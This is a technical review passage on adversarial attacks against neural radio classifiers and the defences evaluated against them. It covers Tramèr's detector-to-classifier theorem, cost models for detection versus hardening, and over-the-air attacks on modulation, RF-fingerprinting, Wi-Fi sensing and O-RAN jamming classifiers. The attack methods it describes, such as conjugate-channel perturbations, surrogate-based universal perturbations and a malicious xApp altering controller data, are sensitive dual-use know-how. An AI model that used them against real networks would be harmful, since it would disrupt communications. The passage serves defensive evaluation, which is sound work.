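Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ can build a classifier robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$, given unlimited computing time. This holds even though detection looks easier than classification, since a detector does not have to work out what the signal was before the attack.

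A detector here means a complete system that either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on a clean signal $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every signal within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. The new classifier uses this detector as follows when it receives a signal $r$:

1. It runs the detector on $r$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier gives the same one.
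2. If the detector rejects $r$, the classifier searches all the signals within $\varepsilon/2$ of $r$ for one that the detector accepts, and gives that signal's label.
3. If there is no such signal, it guesses.

Now suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to produce $r$. Any label from step 1 must be correct, because $r$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The search in step 2 cannot fail, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $r$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different signal $x'$ first, but then

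$$d(x,x')\le d(x,r)+d(r,x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon .$$

So $x'$ also lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and a robust detector accepts a signal that close only if it labels the signal correctly. The classifier therefore gives the correct label, without guessing, for every signal on which the detector was robust.

Radio engineers know this argument from error-correcting codes. If a transmitter sends every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in each group of three, because turning 000 into 111 takes three errors. It can correct only one, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to what it received.

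Halving the perturbation distance cuts the perturbation's power to a quarter, or by 6 dB, so a detector robust at a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −20 dB implies a classifier equally robust at −26 dB. Conversely, a defender with a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can build a detector robust at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any signal that has a differently labelled signal within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. However, the detector's accuracy on clean signals falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

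Nobody could run the new classifier in practice, because a signal in RML2016.10a has 256 values and trying just two settings for each would mean running the detector about $10^{77}$ times. The result still matters because the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers today are limited by data, not computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarially trained networks can already classify every attacked image in the training set correctly. If he is right, a detector whose test results imply a far better classifier than anyone has built is probably weaker than those results suggest.

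He used this to check 14 published image detectors. For each, he subtracted the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the ordinary error rate from 100% to get a minimum for the accuracy its designers were claiming. One detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives 56% for perturbations up to distance 4. The best known classifier reached only 10% at distance 2. The claims for twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known, mainly because most designers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks.

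The accuracy of a certified defence is proven rather than measured in tests. The best certified classifier for the CIFAR-10 photographs was 39% accurate when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 parts in 255. A certified detector reached 37% at 8 parts in 255. Letting a model reject inputs therefore roughly doubled the change it could withstand at similar accuracy, as the theorem predicts.

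### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem weakens the claim that detection easily avoids the difficulty of robust classification. On present evidence, rejection gains about 6 dB at the same accuracy. That is still useful in radio, because an attacker in free space would have to halve its distance from the receiver to make up for it.

The theorem does not show how to fool any particular detector or prove that one must fail. A surprising claim could be true, but it would also imply a breakthrough in classification. Unsurprising claims can also be false. The best classifiers could match the claims made for only two of the 14 detectors, and Tramèr and colleagues had circumvented one of those two the year before.

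The theorem also does not rule out a fast detector for a task where robust classification is computationally hard, because the classifier it constructs from a detector is so slow. It covers only perturbations whose size obeys the triangle inequality, which the proof used to put $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr points out that this excludes stickers on images, which researchers measure by the area they cover. A strong burst of interference limited to a few consecutive samples would be a similar case in radio. Tests that compare batches of signals or monitor a base station's rewards do not accept or reject single inputs, so the theorem does not apply to them as it stands.

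Finally, the theorem is about the worst case. A detector that catches 98.5% of attacks designed without knowledge of it is useful until attackers learn about it.

### Wireless defences of 2025 and 2026

Researchers working on modulation classifiers have adopted adaptive testing unevenly, as four recent defences show.

| Defence | Tested against an attacker who knew it? | Tested on an attack unseen in training? | Performance under attack |
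|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator token | Yes, with attacks aimed at classifier and detector together | Yes, trained on projected gradient descent and tested on two other attacks as well | Missed 32% of projected gradient descent attacks at −10 dB |
| JiT-based denoiser | Missing: no attack reported against the denoiser | Yes, all seven attacks were new to it | Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 22.8% under the worst attack |
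| SHAP-based defence | Missing: the attack model covers only the classifier | Yes, but averaged with the attack used in training | Gains of 25 to 51 points over no defence under three strong attacks |
| Meta-learning with adaptation | No, the attacks came from substitute networks | Yes, five of 55 kinds of attack | 39% errors after ten labelled signals per modulation, on a new channel |

*Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* has the most demanding test of the four. Its iterative attacks target both outputs by adding the classifier's loss to the detector's, which is the obvious choice, and Carlini and Wagner found obvious choices unreliable. The attack in the printed algorithm makes the signal look clean to the detector, but the version described in the text would make it look more suspicious. Projected gradient descent evaded the detector more often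 than the one-step attack did, which suggests that the researchers ran the version in the algorithm.

*Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) also gives the attacker full knowledge, including the architecture, parameters and training data. It trains a small transformer to imitate a larger, robust one and has no separate detector, so an ordinary white-box attack on the model tests the whole defence. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* reports that this distilled model becomes less robust when the perturbation is large.

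The denoiser faced the widest range of attacks, but a wide range is no substitute for attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. One result raises the concern that these attacks were not designed that way. AutoAttack includes an improved form of projected gradient descent that, according to *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks*, adjusts its step size and uses momentum to avoid getting stuck. It should do more damage than the plain version. Yet at the weakest setting of each attack, the denoised classifier was 46.7% accurate under AutoAttack and 42.3% under plain projected gradient descent. That would make sense if the researchers had optimised both attacks against the classifier without the denoiser, because an attack that is better at fooling the classifier alone is not necessarily better at surviving the denoiser.

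This also makes the denoiser's lead over adversarial training hard to interpret. If the researchers attacked the adversarially trained classifier directly, as is usual, that classifier faced an attacker who knew the whole defence, while the denoiser did not.

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* describes its network as projecting attacked signals back onto the set of clean ones. However, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that other denoising defences rarely restore the original input and more often weaken perturbations by smoothing them into consistent directions. It also found that a common attack shortcut, which treats the cleaning step as if it left the input unchanged, works against simple filters but much less well against diffusion-based denoisers. If this shortcut failed against the radio denoiser, that would therefore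 be poor evidence that the denoiser is secure.

The theorem gives a rough check on the SHAP-based defence. Dong and colleagues report a false alarm rate of about 3% and almost no misses for projected gradient descent attacks that could change each I or Q value by up to 0.1. If the detector did as well against every perturbation up to that size, there would be a classifier whose accuracy under perturbations up to 0.05 was within about three percentage points of its accuracy on clean signals. Their own adversarially trained classifier performed about as well as the full defence only for perturbations up to 0.025. The detector probably does worse against some perturbations up to 0.1. It already catches weaker attacks and Carlini-Wagner attacks less often, and the theorem covers those too.

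The meta-learning defence in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* is built for unfamiliar attacks by outsiders, so testing it with substitute networks is reasonable. But the test does not show how the defence would perform against someone who knew the model or how it adapts. Son and colleagues' evolutionary defence is even harder to assess because they do not report its accuracy under attack.

All four defences were tested on unfamiliar attacks, but most of these closely resembled the familiar ones. None of the four papers uses JSMA, an attack that changes only a few input values. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* warns that a defence that stops the fast gradient sign method and similar attacks may fail against JSMA.

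Defences for O-RAN need separate tests, because the attacker there may be part of the network. In *Rogue Cell* (2025), for example, an untrusted cell misleads the traffic-steering xApp, and the defence is an autoencoder-based detector.

### Whether radio conditions protect a known defence

Wireless researchers can reply that these tests are too harsh. An attacker who knows the defence does not necessarily know the channel, and a perturbation that arrives with the wrong phase may do nothing. An outsider attacking over the air also has limited power and usually cannot see the model's outputs. NES, one of the attacks on the denoiser, needs those outputs, though it does not need the model's parameters. It tries about 30 variations in each of 50 steps, which requires about 1,500 outputs for a single signal.

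Limits on an attacker's channel knowledge, power and feedback are a good reason to expect fewer successful attacks, but they are not evidence for any particular defence, because they apply even when there is no defence. Suppose an uncertain channel cuts an attack's success rate from 90% to 30%, and adding a detector that the attacker knows about cuts it to 28%. The receiver is fairly safe, but the detector has contributed almost nothing. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to test an attacker who knows about the detector both with and without it, keeping the channel, power and feedback the same.

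An attacker's limited power helps the defender only if the defence raises the power needed by a useful amount. The digit detector raised it by only 0.8 dB, which a radio attacker in free space could offset by moving about 9% closer to the receiver. The attacker's uncertainty also protects the defender less when the attacker can keep trying. An attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts, and one success may be enough against a base station that shares a channel with radar.

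Lack of feedback does not fully protect a model, because an attacker can train a surrogate without ever querying the original, and public datasets and published designs make this easier. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) studies an eavesdropper who identifies transmitters from their signals. When the eavesdropper was unaware of the perturbation, a transmitter could craft one that transferred to the eavesdropper's model. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* presents attacks on xApps and rApps that require no access to the model. These attackers change measurements instead of transmitting a waveform, so an uncertain channel may not hinder them.

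The reply is weakest when the attacker is the transmitter. This is the case in the scenario behind the indicator token, where military units disguise their own signals from an opposing force. The transmitter knows the signal in advance and the perturbation arrives synchronised with it, so the main remaining limit is how much disturbance its own receiver can tolerate.

The attacks on the indicator token assume that the attacker knows the exact samples at the receiver, so the 32% miss rate is probably too high for an outsider with a separate and uncertain channel. It may be more accurate for a transmitter disguising its own signal, although even that attacker would not know the receiver's noise.

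## What each strategy costs

A defence that withstands an attacker who knows how it works can still do more harm than the attacks it prevents. Hardening usually reduces performance on every input, whether or not anyone is attacking. A detector also takes time to check every input, but most of its overhead comes after an alarm, when the receiver has to discard data, switch to another method or retrain.

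### Costs on every input

According to *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, most defences lower clean accuracy. The loss varies widely. The hybrid defence's adversarially trained network lost none, while switching the denoiser to its stronger setting reduced clean accuracy by ten percentage points.

Hardening need not slow the model down. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested defensive distillation on an over-the-air testbed. Their xApp used a classifier to detect jamming of phone transmissions, and a malicious xApp altered the data in the controller's database before the classifier read them. They kept both classifiers they tested small so they could decide within the control loop. One had 163,922 parameters and read spectrograms, which show a signal's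 frequencies over time. The other had 6,546 parameters and read four performance measurements from each of 15 time windows.

| Classifier | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrograms | 98% | 0% | 96% |
| Performance measurements | 97.9% | 3.7% | 98.3% |

A distilled network of the same size takes no longer to run. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. After distillation, the second classifier was slightly more accurate under attack than it had originally been without one, so the perturbations barely affected it. It may be more robust, or its gradients may have been too small to give the attack a useful direction.

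Other defences add delay, and how much delay is acceptable depends on where the model runs. In common configurations, a 5G slot, the basic unit of scheduling, lasts between 0.125 and 1 millisecond. An xApp has between 10 milliseconds and 1 second to collect the measurements, run any defence, make the decision and send the command.

*Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token* reports how long several defences took to process 1,000 signals on a desktop graphics processor. The table below divides these times by 1,000 to give the average time per signal. The figures for randomised smoothing are estimates, calculated by multiplying the transformer's time by the number of noisy copies.

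| Defence | Time per signal or response | Within a 1 ms slot? | Within 10 ms? | Within 1 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled transformer | 0.09 ms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarially trained transformer, with or without indicator token | 0.21 ms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural rejection | 2.43 ms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smoothing with 20 copies | 4.2 ms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adapting a meta-learned classifier | 464 ms | No | No | Yes |
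| Smoothing with 10,000 copies | 2.1 s | No | No | No |
| Adapting an untrained classifier | 16.8 s | No | No | No |

Only the distilled transformer would fit into the shortest slot. These times are averages over many signals, so a single signal may take longer, and a small radio has a much slower processor.

A receiver that monitors a channel continuously must also check signals as fast as they arrive. At a million samples a second, a new signal of 128 samples arrives every 0.128 milliseconds. At the measured speeds, the network with the indicator token could check about three signals in five, and neural rejection about one in 19. The rest would go unchecked unless the operator bought more hardware.

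*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) describes three safeguards built into an O-RAN controller. The first compares messages from base stations with known malicious patterns, and saves time by not decoding them. The second looks for anomalies in the performance measurements, and the third checks that the code of each running xApp has not changed. In tests with a commercial network emulator, the safeguards added less than 80 milliseconds for 500 phones. That is acceptable if the xApp acts once a second but could be far too slow if it acts every 10 milliseconds. If the delay grows in proportion to the number of phones, 50 phones could add as much as 8 milliseconds, leaving little of a 10-millisecond loop for the decision itself.

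An operator can avoid the delay by running a detector alongside the xApp instead of in front of it. Alimohammadi and colleagues' anomaly detector, for example, is an xApp that receives the same measurements as the others. But unless the other xApps wait for its result, they may already have acted on false data by the time it raises an alarm.

Memory figures are harder to interpret. On the desktop computer, neural rejection used 1,339 MB, the transformer with the indicator token 1,568 MB and the ordinary transformer 1,678 MB. Adding a token should not save memory, and the parameters of the larger classifier on the O-RAN testbed need less than 1 MB at four bytes each. General software therefore probably took up most of the measured memory, so the figures are a poor guide to what a small radio would need.

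None of the papers on the indicator token, the SHAP-based defence, meta-learning or evolutionary defence reports energy use, although *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* is about energy. Neural rejection takes more than 11 times as long per signal as the indicator token, so on the same processor at the same power it would also use more than 11 times as much energy. In 2020, Sagduyu and colleagues found so little work on embedded processors that they could not say whether existing methods met the delay and power limits of wireless security. They judged that field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits, run faster and use less power than embedded graphics processors but are harder to program. These chips may therefore suit a fixed, hardened model better than a defence that keeps changing.

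### Costs after an alarm

When the system rejects a signal, it loses the information in that signal. The loss is small if the signal was attacked, because the receiver would probably have misread it. A false alarm discards a signal that the receiver would probably have read correctly.

Responses that adapt the model take more resources. The SHAP-based defence needs 330 labelled signals of 128 samples each, a total of 42,240 samples, which last 42 milliseconds at a million samples a second. Dong and colleagues then fine-tune the second classifier on 2,000 attacked signals in batches of 20 for up to 60 passes, or at most 6,000 updates. They do not report how long this takes. The fine-tuned classifier also takes shorter inputs than the original, so a chip with fixed circuits might need a new design as well as new parameters.

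Extra training before deployment can help a classifier adapt faster. In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, ordinary training took 382 seconds. Adversarial training added only 10% to this, probably because the researchers generated the attacks on separate networks and did not count the time spent training those. Meta-learning took 228 seconds longer than ordinary training but saved 2.4 seconds each time the classifier adapted, so it would reduce total computing time after about 94 adaptations. It may be worthwhile after far fewer, because the classifier is vulnerable while it adapts but not while it trains in a laboratory.

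The receiver also needs labelled signals, but it can use fewer if it computes for longer. After meta-learning, ordinary fine-tuning needed eight labelled signals per modulation and took 0.42 seconds. The full method, which also learns from unlabelled signals, needed five but took slightly longer. For a classifier with only ordinary training, the full method reduced the labelled signals needed from 57 to 26 per modulation and the time from 3.4 to 2.9 seconds.

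Evolutionary defence also requires simulations and repeated updates. Son and colleagues give no measurements, but they accept that the defence could exceed the capacity of devices at the edge of the network. They describe proactive defences as simpler and more efficient.

None of these papers estimates staff time either. If an xApp makes a decision every 10 milliseconds and its detector flags 3% of clean inputs, the detector raises about 260,000 false alarms a day. At one decision a second, it would still raise about 2,600. Staff can't investigate that many, so the response has to be automatic, and they can at most review summaries or unusual clusters of alarms.

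### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a detector flags 3% of clean inputs, roughly the rate of the SHAP-based detector, and catches 99% of attacks. If an attacker perturbs 1,000 of a million inputs, the detector catches 990 of them but also flags 29,970 of the 999,000 clean inputs, so only about 3% of its alarms are real.

In general, if $q$ is the share of inputs that are attacked, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

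$$\Pr(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{q\,d}{q\,d+(1-q)\,f}.$$

With the same detector, 25% of alarms would be real if 1% of inputs were attacked, and 79% if 10% were. In a test set where half the inputs are attacked, like the one for the indicator token, 97% would be real. A detector can therefore look reliable in the laboratory and still raise mostly false alarms in use if attacks are rare.

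Catching the remaining 1% of attacks would hardly help, because the false alarms come from the far larger number of clean inputs. If one input in 1,000 is attacked, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real.

The receiver could instead wait for two alarms in a row. If errors on successive signals were independent, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.09% while detection of a continuing attack would stay at 98%, so about 52% of these double alarms would be real. But a fade or a burst of interference can affect several signals in succession, which makes false alarms cluster. Waiting also lets the first attacked signal through.

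A detector can be useful despite many false alarms, depending on what each alarm triggers. Thirty false alarms for each real one may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check that takes a millisecond of spare computing time, but they are unacceptable if each alarm shuts down a cell.

### When detection is cheaper than hardening

A simple model of how these losses interact compares the average losses from two defences. In Barth and colleagues' model, by contrast, the defender divides a fixed budget among routes of attack. Losses here are those above the system's normal error, and a completely wasted decision counts as 1. The example values are illustrative, not measurements of any real system.

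| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | Share of inputs that are attacked | Varies |
| $a$ | Extra loss on a clean input because of hardening | 0.03 |
| $h$ | Average loss on an attacked input with hardening | 0.4 |
| $f$ | False alarm rate | 0.03 |
| $r$ | Loss from responding to an alarm, real or false | 0.5 |
| $d$ | Share of attacks detected | 0.9 |
| $e$ | Average loss from an undetected attack on an unhardened model | 0.9 |

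The average loss per input is

$$C_{\text{hardening}}=(1-q)\,a+q\,h,$$

$$C_{\text{detection}}=(1-q)\,f\,r+q\,\big[(1-d)\,e+d\,r\big].$$

On a clean input, hardening costs 0.03 and detection 0.015, because only 3% of clean inputs cause an alarm and each alarm costs 0.5. On an attacked input, hardening costs 0.4 and detection 0.54. Detection is therefore cheaper when attacks are rare and hardening when they are common. The two costs are equal at

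$$q^{*}=\frac{a-fr}{(a-fr)+(1-d)\,e+d\,r-h}=\frac{0.015}{0.155}\approx 9.7\% .$$

If an attacker who knows the detector cuts the detection rate to 0.3, the loss per attacked input rises to 0.78 and the threshold falls to about 3.8%. The table gives the total loss over 1,000 inputs.

| Share of inputs attacked | Hardening | Detection, $d=0.9$ | Detection, $d=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30.4 | 15.5 | 15.8 |
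| 1% | 33.7 | 20.3 | 22.7 |
| 5% | 48.5 | 41.3 | 53.3 |
| 10% | 67.0 | 67.5 | 91.5 |
| 20% | 104.0 | 120.0 | 168.0 |

When attacks are very rare, even a weak detector results in about half the loss of hardening. This is because it leaves clean inputs alone, not because it stops attacks. With no defence, the loss at an attack rate of 0.1% would be only 0.9.

The comparison also has to assume that the attacker adapts to both defences, because an attacker who knows the hardened model may do more damage to it too. If $h$ rises to 0.6 while $d$ falls to 0.3, the threshold is about 7.7%, not 3.8%.

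The result also depends on the other values. At the 10% false alarm rate that researchers chose for neural rejection, detection would have an expected loss of 0.05 on a clean input, and hardening would have the lower overall loss however rare attacks were. The same would be true if hardening did not reduce clean accuracy, as in the hybrid's experiment. But if a good fallback reduced $r$ below about 0.34, detection would have the lower loss at every level of attack, so improving the fallback can matter more than improving the detector.

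The formula leaves out the time and energy the detector uses on every input. Counting these as just 0.01 per input would lower the threshold at $d=0.9$ from 9.7% to 3.2%.

By the same arithmetic, a hardened model with a detector costs 0.045 on a clean input and 0.49 on an attacked one if the two fail independently. Both figures are higher than for hardening alone, because responding to an alarm costs 0.5, while trusting the hardened model on an attacked input costs only 0.4 on average. If responding cost only $r=0.1$, the combination would cost less than hardening alone once attackers perturbed more than about 1.1% of inputs, but detection alone would cost even less until they perturbed 37.5%.

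### When one failure is catastrophic

Suppose each wrong decision under attack causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 1, because it makes a base station interfere with a military radar. This multiplies $h$ and $e$ by 1,000. Assume for now that the other losses stay the same, so a false alarm still only silences the station for a moment.

An attack on the hardened model now costs 400 on average. With a detection rate of 0.9, an attack on the unhardened model costs about 90, so detection costs less than hardening at any attack rate. With a detection rate of 0.3, an attack on the unhardened model costs about 630, and hardening costs less once more than about one input in 15,000 is attacked. False alarms and lost clean accuracy now hardly matter, and the better defence is the one that lets fewer attacks succeed. With these values, detection is better if it catches more than about 56% of attacks.

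But the hardened model's extra errors on clean inputs may also be catastrophic, for example if it misses more radars that nobody is trying to hide. If each of those errors also counts as a loss of 1,000, detection has the lower total loss until about 11.5% of inputs are attacked, even if it catches only 30% of attacks.

Averages can also hide how likely a disaster is. If 40% of attacks succeed against the hardened model, the chance of at least one failure over five independent attacks is 92%. The better detector lets 9% succeed, but the chance of at least one failure is still 38% over five attacks and 85% over 20. If both defences were in place and failed independently, 4% of attacks would succeed, and the chance over 20 attacks would be 56%.

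None of these figures is acceptable if a single failure is ruinous. The station would then need a safe default that does not depend on the learned model, such as staying silent unless a conventional radar detector also shows the channel is clear. This rule reduces transmission time every day, but it may be the least harmful option in this case.

### When the attacker chooses how often to attack

An attacker who can see which defence is in place can choose $q$ accordingly. An attacker who loses nothing by attacking will perturb every input. The defender then loses 0.4 per input with hardening and 0.54 with detection, or 0.78 with detection if the attacker is adaptive. A defender who wants to limit the worst case should therefore choose hardening, even if attacks have been rare so far.

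Real attacks use power and may reveal the attacker's position, so an attacker will attack only if the gain outweighs these drawbacks. An attacker who wants to disrupt the network gains from alarms as well as errors, because both harm the defender. With the original values, each attack adds 0.37 to the defender's loss under hardening and 0.525 under detection. If an attack must add more than 0.45 to be worthwhile, hardening deters this attacker but detection does not. The defender then loses 0.03 per input with hardening and 0.54 with detection.

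An attacker who wants to deceive the model gains nothing from an alarm. This attacker still gains 0.37 per attack against the hardened model, but only 0.09 against the detector, from the loss caused by undetected attacks. If an attack must gain more than 0.2 to be worthwhile, detection deters this attacker but hardening doesn't. The defender then loses 0.4 per input with hardening and only 0.015 with detection. Detection loses this advantage if the detector works poorly. At a detection rate of 0.3, the attacker gains 0.63 per attack, more than against the hardened model.

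The attacker can also choose when to attack. An attacker that targets 1% of a day's decisions can spread the attacks out or run them continuously for about 14 minutes. The model adds up the errors, so it gives the same total loss either way. Users may hardly notice scattered errors, but 14 minutes of failures could cut off everyone in the cell. A defender who chose detection because attacks were rare on average would face an attack on every input during the continuous attack.

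## What tests on radios and open networks show

Most published success rates for these attacks come from perturbations that researchers added to stored signals. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026), which studies receivers that use neural networks to recover the transmitted bits, still takes this shortcut. It injects the perturbation directly at the antennas with perfect timing, and describes the result as a weakness of the receiver model rather than an attack that could be carried out over the air. Fewer studies test attacks on real hardware, and each leaves out a different part of the problem.

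### What an attacker has to get right

Power is often the easiest requirement for an attacker to meet. In free space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so an attacker transmitting at the same power as the legitimate transmitter, but from ten times as far from the receiver, still achieves a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −20 dB. With an exponent of 2.7 instead of 2, which Kim and colleagues chose for urban areas, the ratio is −27 dB.

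Phase and timing are harder for an attacker to get right. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so a 3 cm change in the path from the attacker to the receiver reverses the sign of the perturbation. At 10 million samples a second, the signal travels 30 metres between samples, so if the attacker misjudges the path length by 30 metres, the perturbation arrives a whole sample early or late.

A receiver with several antennas restricts the attacker further. Someone altering stored samples can choose a separate perturbation for every antenna, but an attacker transmitting from one antenna sends a single waveform, and the channel determines how it appears at each of the receiver's antennas. The neural-receiver study notes that a real jammer's channel would limit the directions its perturbation could take, and that the receiver could estimate this channel.

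Suppose an attacker knows the channel and wants a perturbation $\delta_j$ to arrive at sample $j$, where the channel gain is $h_j$. The best method in Kim and colleagues' simulations is to transmit $h_j^*\delta_j$, where $h_j^*$ is the complex conjugate of the gain. The perturbation then arrives as $|h_j|^2\delta_j$, with the right phase and with most of its power where the channel is strong. The more obvious method, transmitting $\delta_j/h_j$ to cancel out the channel, performed worse.

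For example, suppose an attacker wants equal perturbations on two samples with channel gains of 1 and 0.1. Cancelling the channel spends 99% of the transmitted power on the weak sample, and only 2% of the total reaches the receiver. Multiplying by the channel's conjugate instead spends 99% on the strong sample, and 99% of the total reaches the receiver. By the linear approximation behind the fast gradient method, the conjugate method raises the classifier's loss about five times as much.

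Kim and colleagues also found that knowing the channel helped an attacker more than knowing the signal. A universal perturbation designed from 40 previously collected signals and the exact channel did more damage than attacks designed for the exact signal by an attacker who knew only the channel's statistical distribution. When the attacker also had to use a surrogate model with a different design, the attack at high power was about as weak as one that ignored the channel.

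### Tests with real radios

*Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* tested attacks with two software-defined radios, which do most of their signal processing in software, and found that the attacks still worked after transmission. The classifier distinguished 24 modulations and was 82.5% accurate on simulated signals with a signal-to-noise ratio above 10 dB. Sending the signals 1.2 metres through the air lowered its accuracy by 5.4% on clean signals and 3.7% on attacked ones. Increasing the distance to 4.9 metres weakened the signal by 11.8 dB but changed accuracy on both kinds of signal by less than 1%.

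In these tests, though, the transmitter perturbed its own signal. The signal and the perturbation weakened together, so their ratio stayed the same at every distance. The 11.8 dB loss is also almost exactly what free space would cause when the distance quadruples, which suggests a fairly benign channel. The results are good evidence that a transmitter can disguise its own modulation, but they provide little evidence about an outsider attacking someone else's signal.

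The researchers came closer to that case by transmitting a universal perturbation from one radio while a second sent and received the signals. They varied the delay at random so that the two were not synchronised. The attack was only moderately less effective than when one device sent both the perturbation and the signals. They found that adding random phase shifts to the signals while designing the waveform was crucial to making the attack work over the air.

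A cable synchronised the two radios' clocks, which an outsider could not arrange. If the clocks differed by one part in a million, a 5 GHz carrier would be off by 5 kHz. At 10 million samples a second, the perturbation's phase would rotate by half a cycle over the 1,024 samples that the classifier reads. An attack designed for an unknown but constant phase may not survive this rotation.

The perturbation hardly disturbed communication. In the decoding test, it was 14 dB weaker than the signal and raised the bit error rate by less than 1% compared with random noise of the same power. A receiver that monitors only decoding errors would therefore be unlikely to detect an attack.

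Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give more precise figures in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*. Fingerprinting identifies a device by small imperfections in its hardware, such as the way its amplifier distorts the signal. The team recorded ten commercial transmitters that used LoRa, a protocol for low-power devices, and attacked a convolutional neural network and two recurrent ones, an LSTM and a GRU. The table gives the accuracy implied by the attacks' success rates. Guessing among ten devices would be right 10% of the time.

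| Network attacked | Attack and attacker's knowledge | Perturbation-to-signal ratio | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM or GRU | Perturbation tailored to each signal, everything known | −40 dB | Near 0% |
| LSTM | Universal perturbation, everything known | −40 dB | About 20% |
| GRU | Universal perturbation, everything known | −40 dB | About 40% |
| LSTM | Universal perturbation, training data and exact model unknown | −30 dB | 11.8% |
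| GRU | Universal perturbation, different devices and model | −25 dB | Below 25% |
| Convolutional | Universal perturbation, different devices and model, late start | −18 dB | 18.3% |

The last row reports the most realistic test. The attacker built the perturbation using its own set of LoRa devices and its own network. It had to detect each packet before attacking, so the perturbation missed the first two of the eight repeated preamble symbols and began up to another millisecond late. Even so, the victim misidentified 81.7% of packets (the paper's conclusion gives 80.5%). Synchronised attacks did better than unsynchronised ones.

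The universal attacks levelled off at a success rate of about 90%. With enough power, the perturbation made every packet look as if it came from the same device, so packets actually from that device were still labelled correctly. An operator could notice the sudden run of packets apparently from one transmitter.

However, Ma and colleagues added the perturbations to the processed recordings just before the classifier rather than transmitting them, so the attacker's phase and power were exactly right. They describe this as the worst case. The table therefore shows that an attacker may need very little knowledge of the model, but it does not show that the attack would work at −18 dB through a real channel. Neither this study nor the one with two software-defined radios tested a defence.

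*SATversary* (2025), a paper on satellite fingerprinting, uses a test rig between these extremes. Its two radios exchange signals by cable through a channel emulator, a device that imitates attenuation and fading. Because the signals pass through real hardware and the rig can form part of a neural network during training, an attacker could learn to compensate for a real radio's distortions. But the radios again share a clock.

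A real-time attack on Wi-Fi sensing used far more power. Wi-Fi sensing recognises what people are doing from how their bodies change the radio channel. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) describes how to disrupt it by altering the training symbols receivers use to estimate the channel. Computing each perturbation took 0.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds between measurements. The attack's success followed much the same trend over the air as in offline tests.

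At a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −4 dB, 99.7% of packets still arrived and the bit error rate was 0.0003. At −3 dB, 96.3% arrived and the bit error rate was 0.0006. The errors were concentrated in the few packets whose channel estimates the perturbation had ruined. If they had been spread randomly across the 8,000 bits of each packet, only about 9% and 0.8% of packets would have arrived. At −4 dB, the perturbation had 40% of the signal's power, about 40 times as much as in a −20 dB attack, so it should be much easier to detect.

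### Altered measurements in an O-RAN controller

Chiejina and colleagues tested an attack in which a malicious xApp altered the jamming classifier's inputs in the controller's database, so the attack did not have to travel through the air. Their laboratory network had one base station, one phone and one jammer, all built from software-defined radios, with real transmissions at 2.56 GHz. The base station used the highest data rate when the classifier found no jamming and adapted the rate to the conditions when the classifier found jamming.

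For the first classifier, the researchers collected 5,000 spectrograms with jamming and 5,000 without, each covering 10 milliseconds. The second classifier used four measurements: signal quality, data rate, block error rate, and the modulation and coding scheme. Its dataset had 25,286 records. The malicious xApp had complete information about both classifiers.

The attack aimed to hide the jamming so that the base station would keep sending at a rate the jammed channel could not support. Accuracy on spectrograms fell to 0%, which is odd because hiding jamming would leave unjammed signals correctly classified. Either the test counted only jammed signals, or the attack also caused unjammed signals to be classified as jammed.

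The researchers then measured the network for 180 seconds, with jamming in the second half. The attack reduced throughput and increased the block error rate. The one-step fast gradient sign method did slightly more damage than five steps of projected gradient descent. Chiejina and colleagues suggest that the slower attack took longer to alter the newest data. In a working controller, a weaker attack that finishes before the xApp reads the database can do more damage than a stronger one that finishes afterwards.

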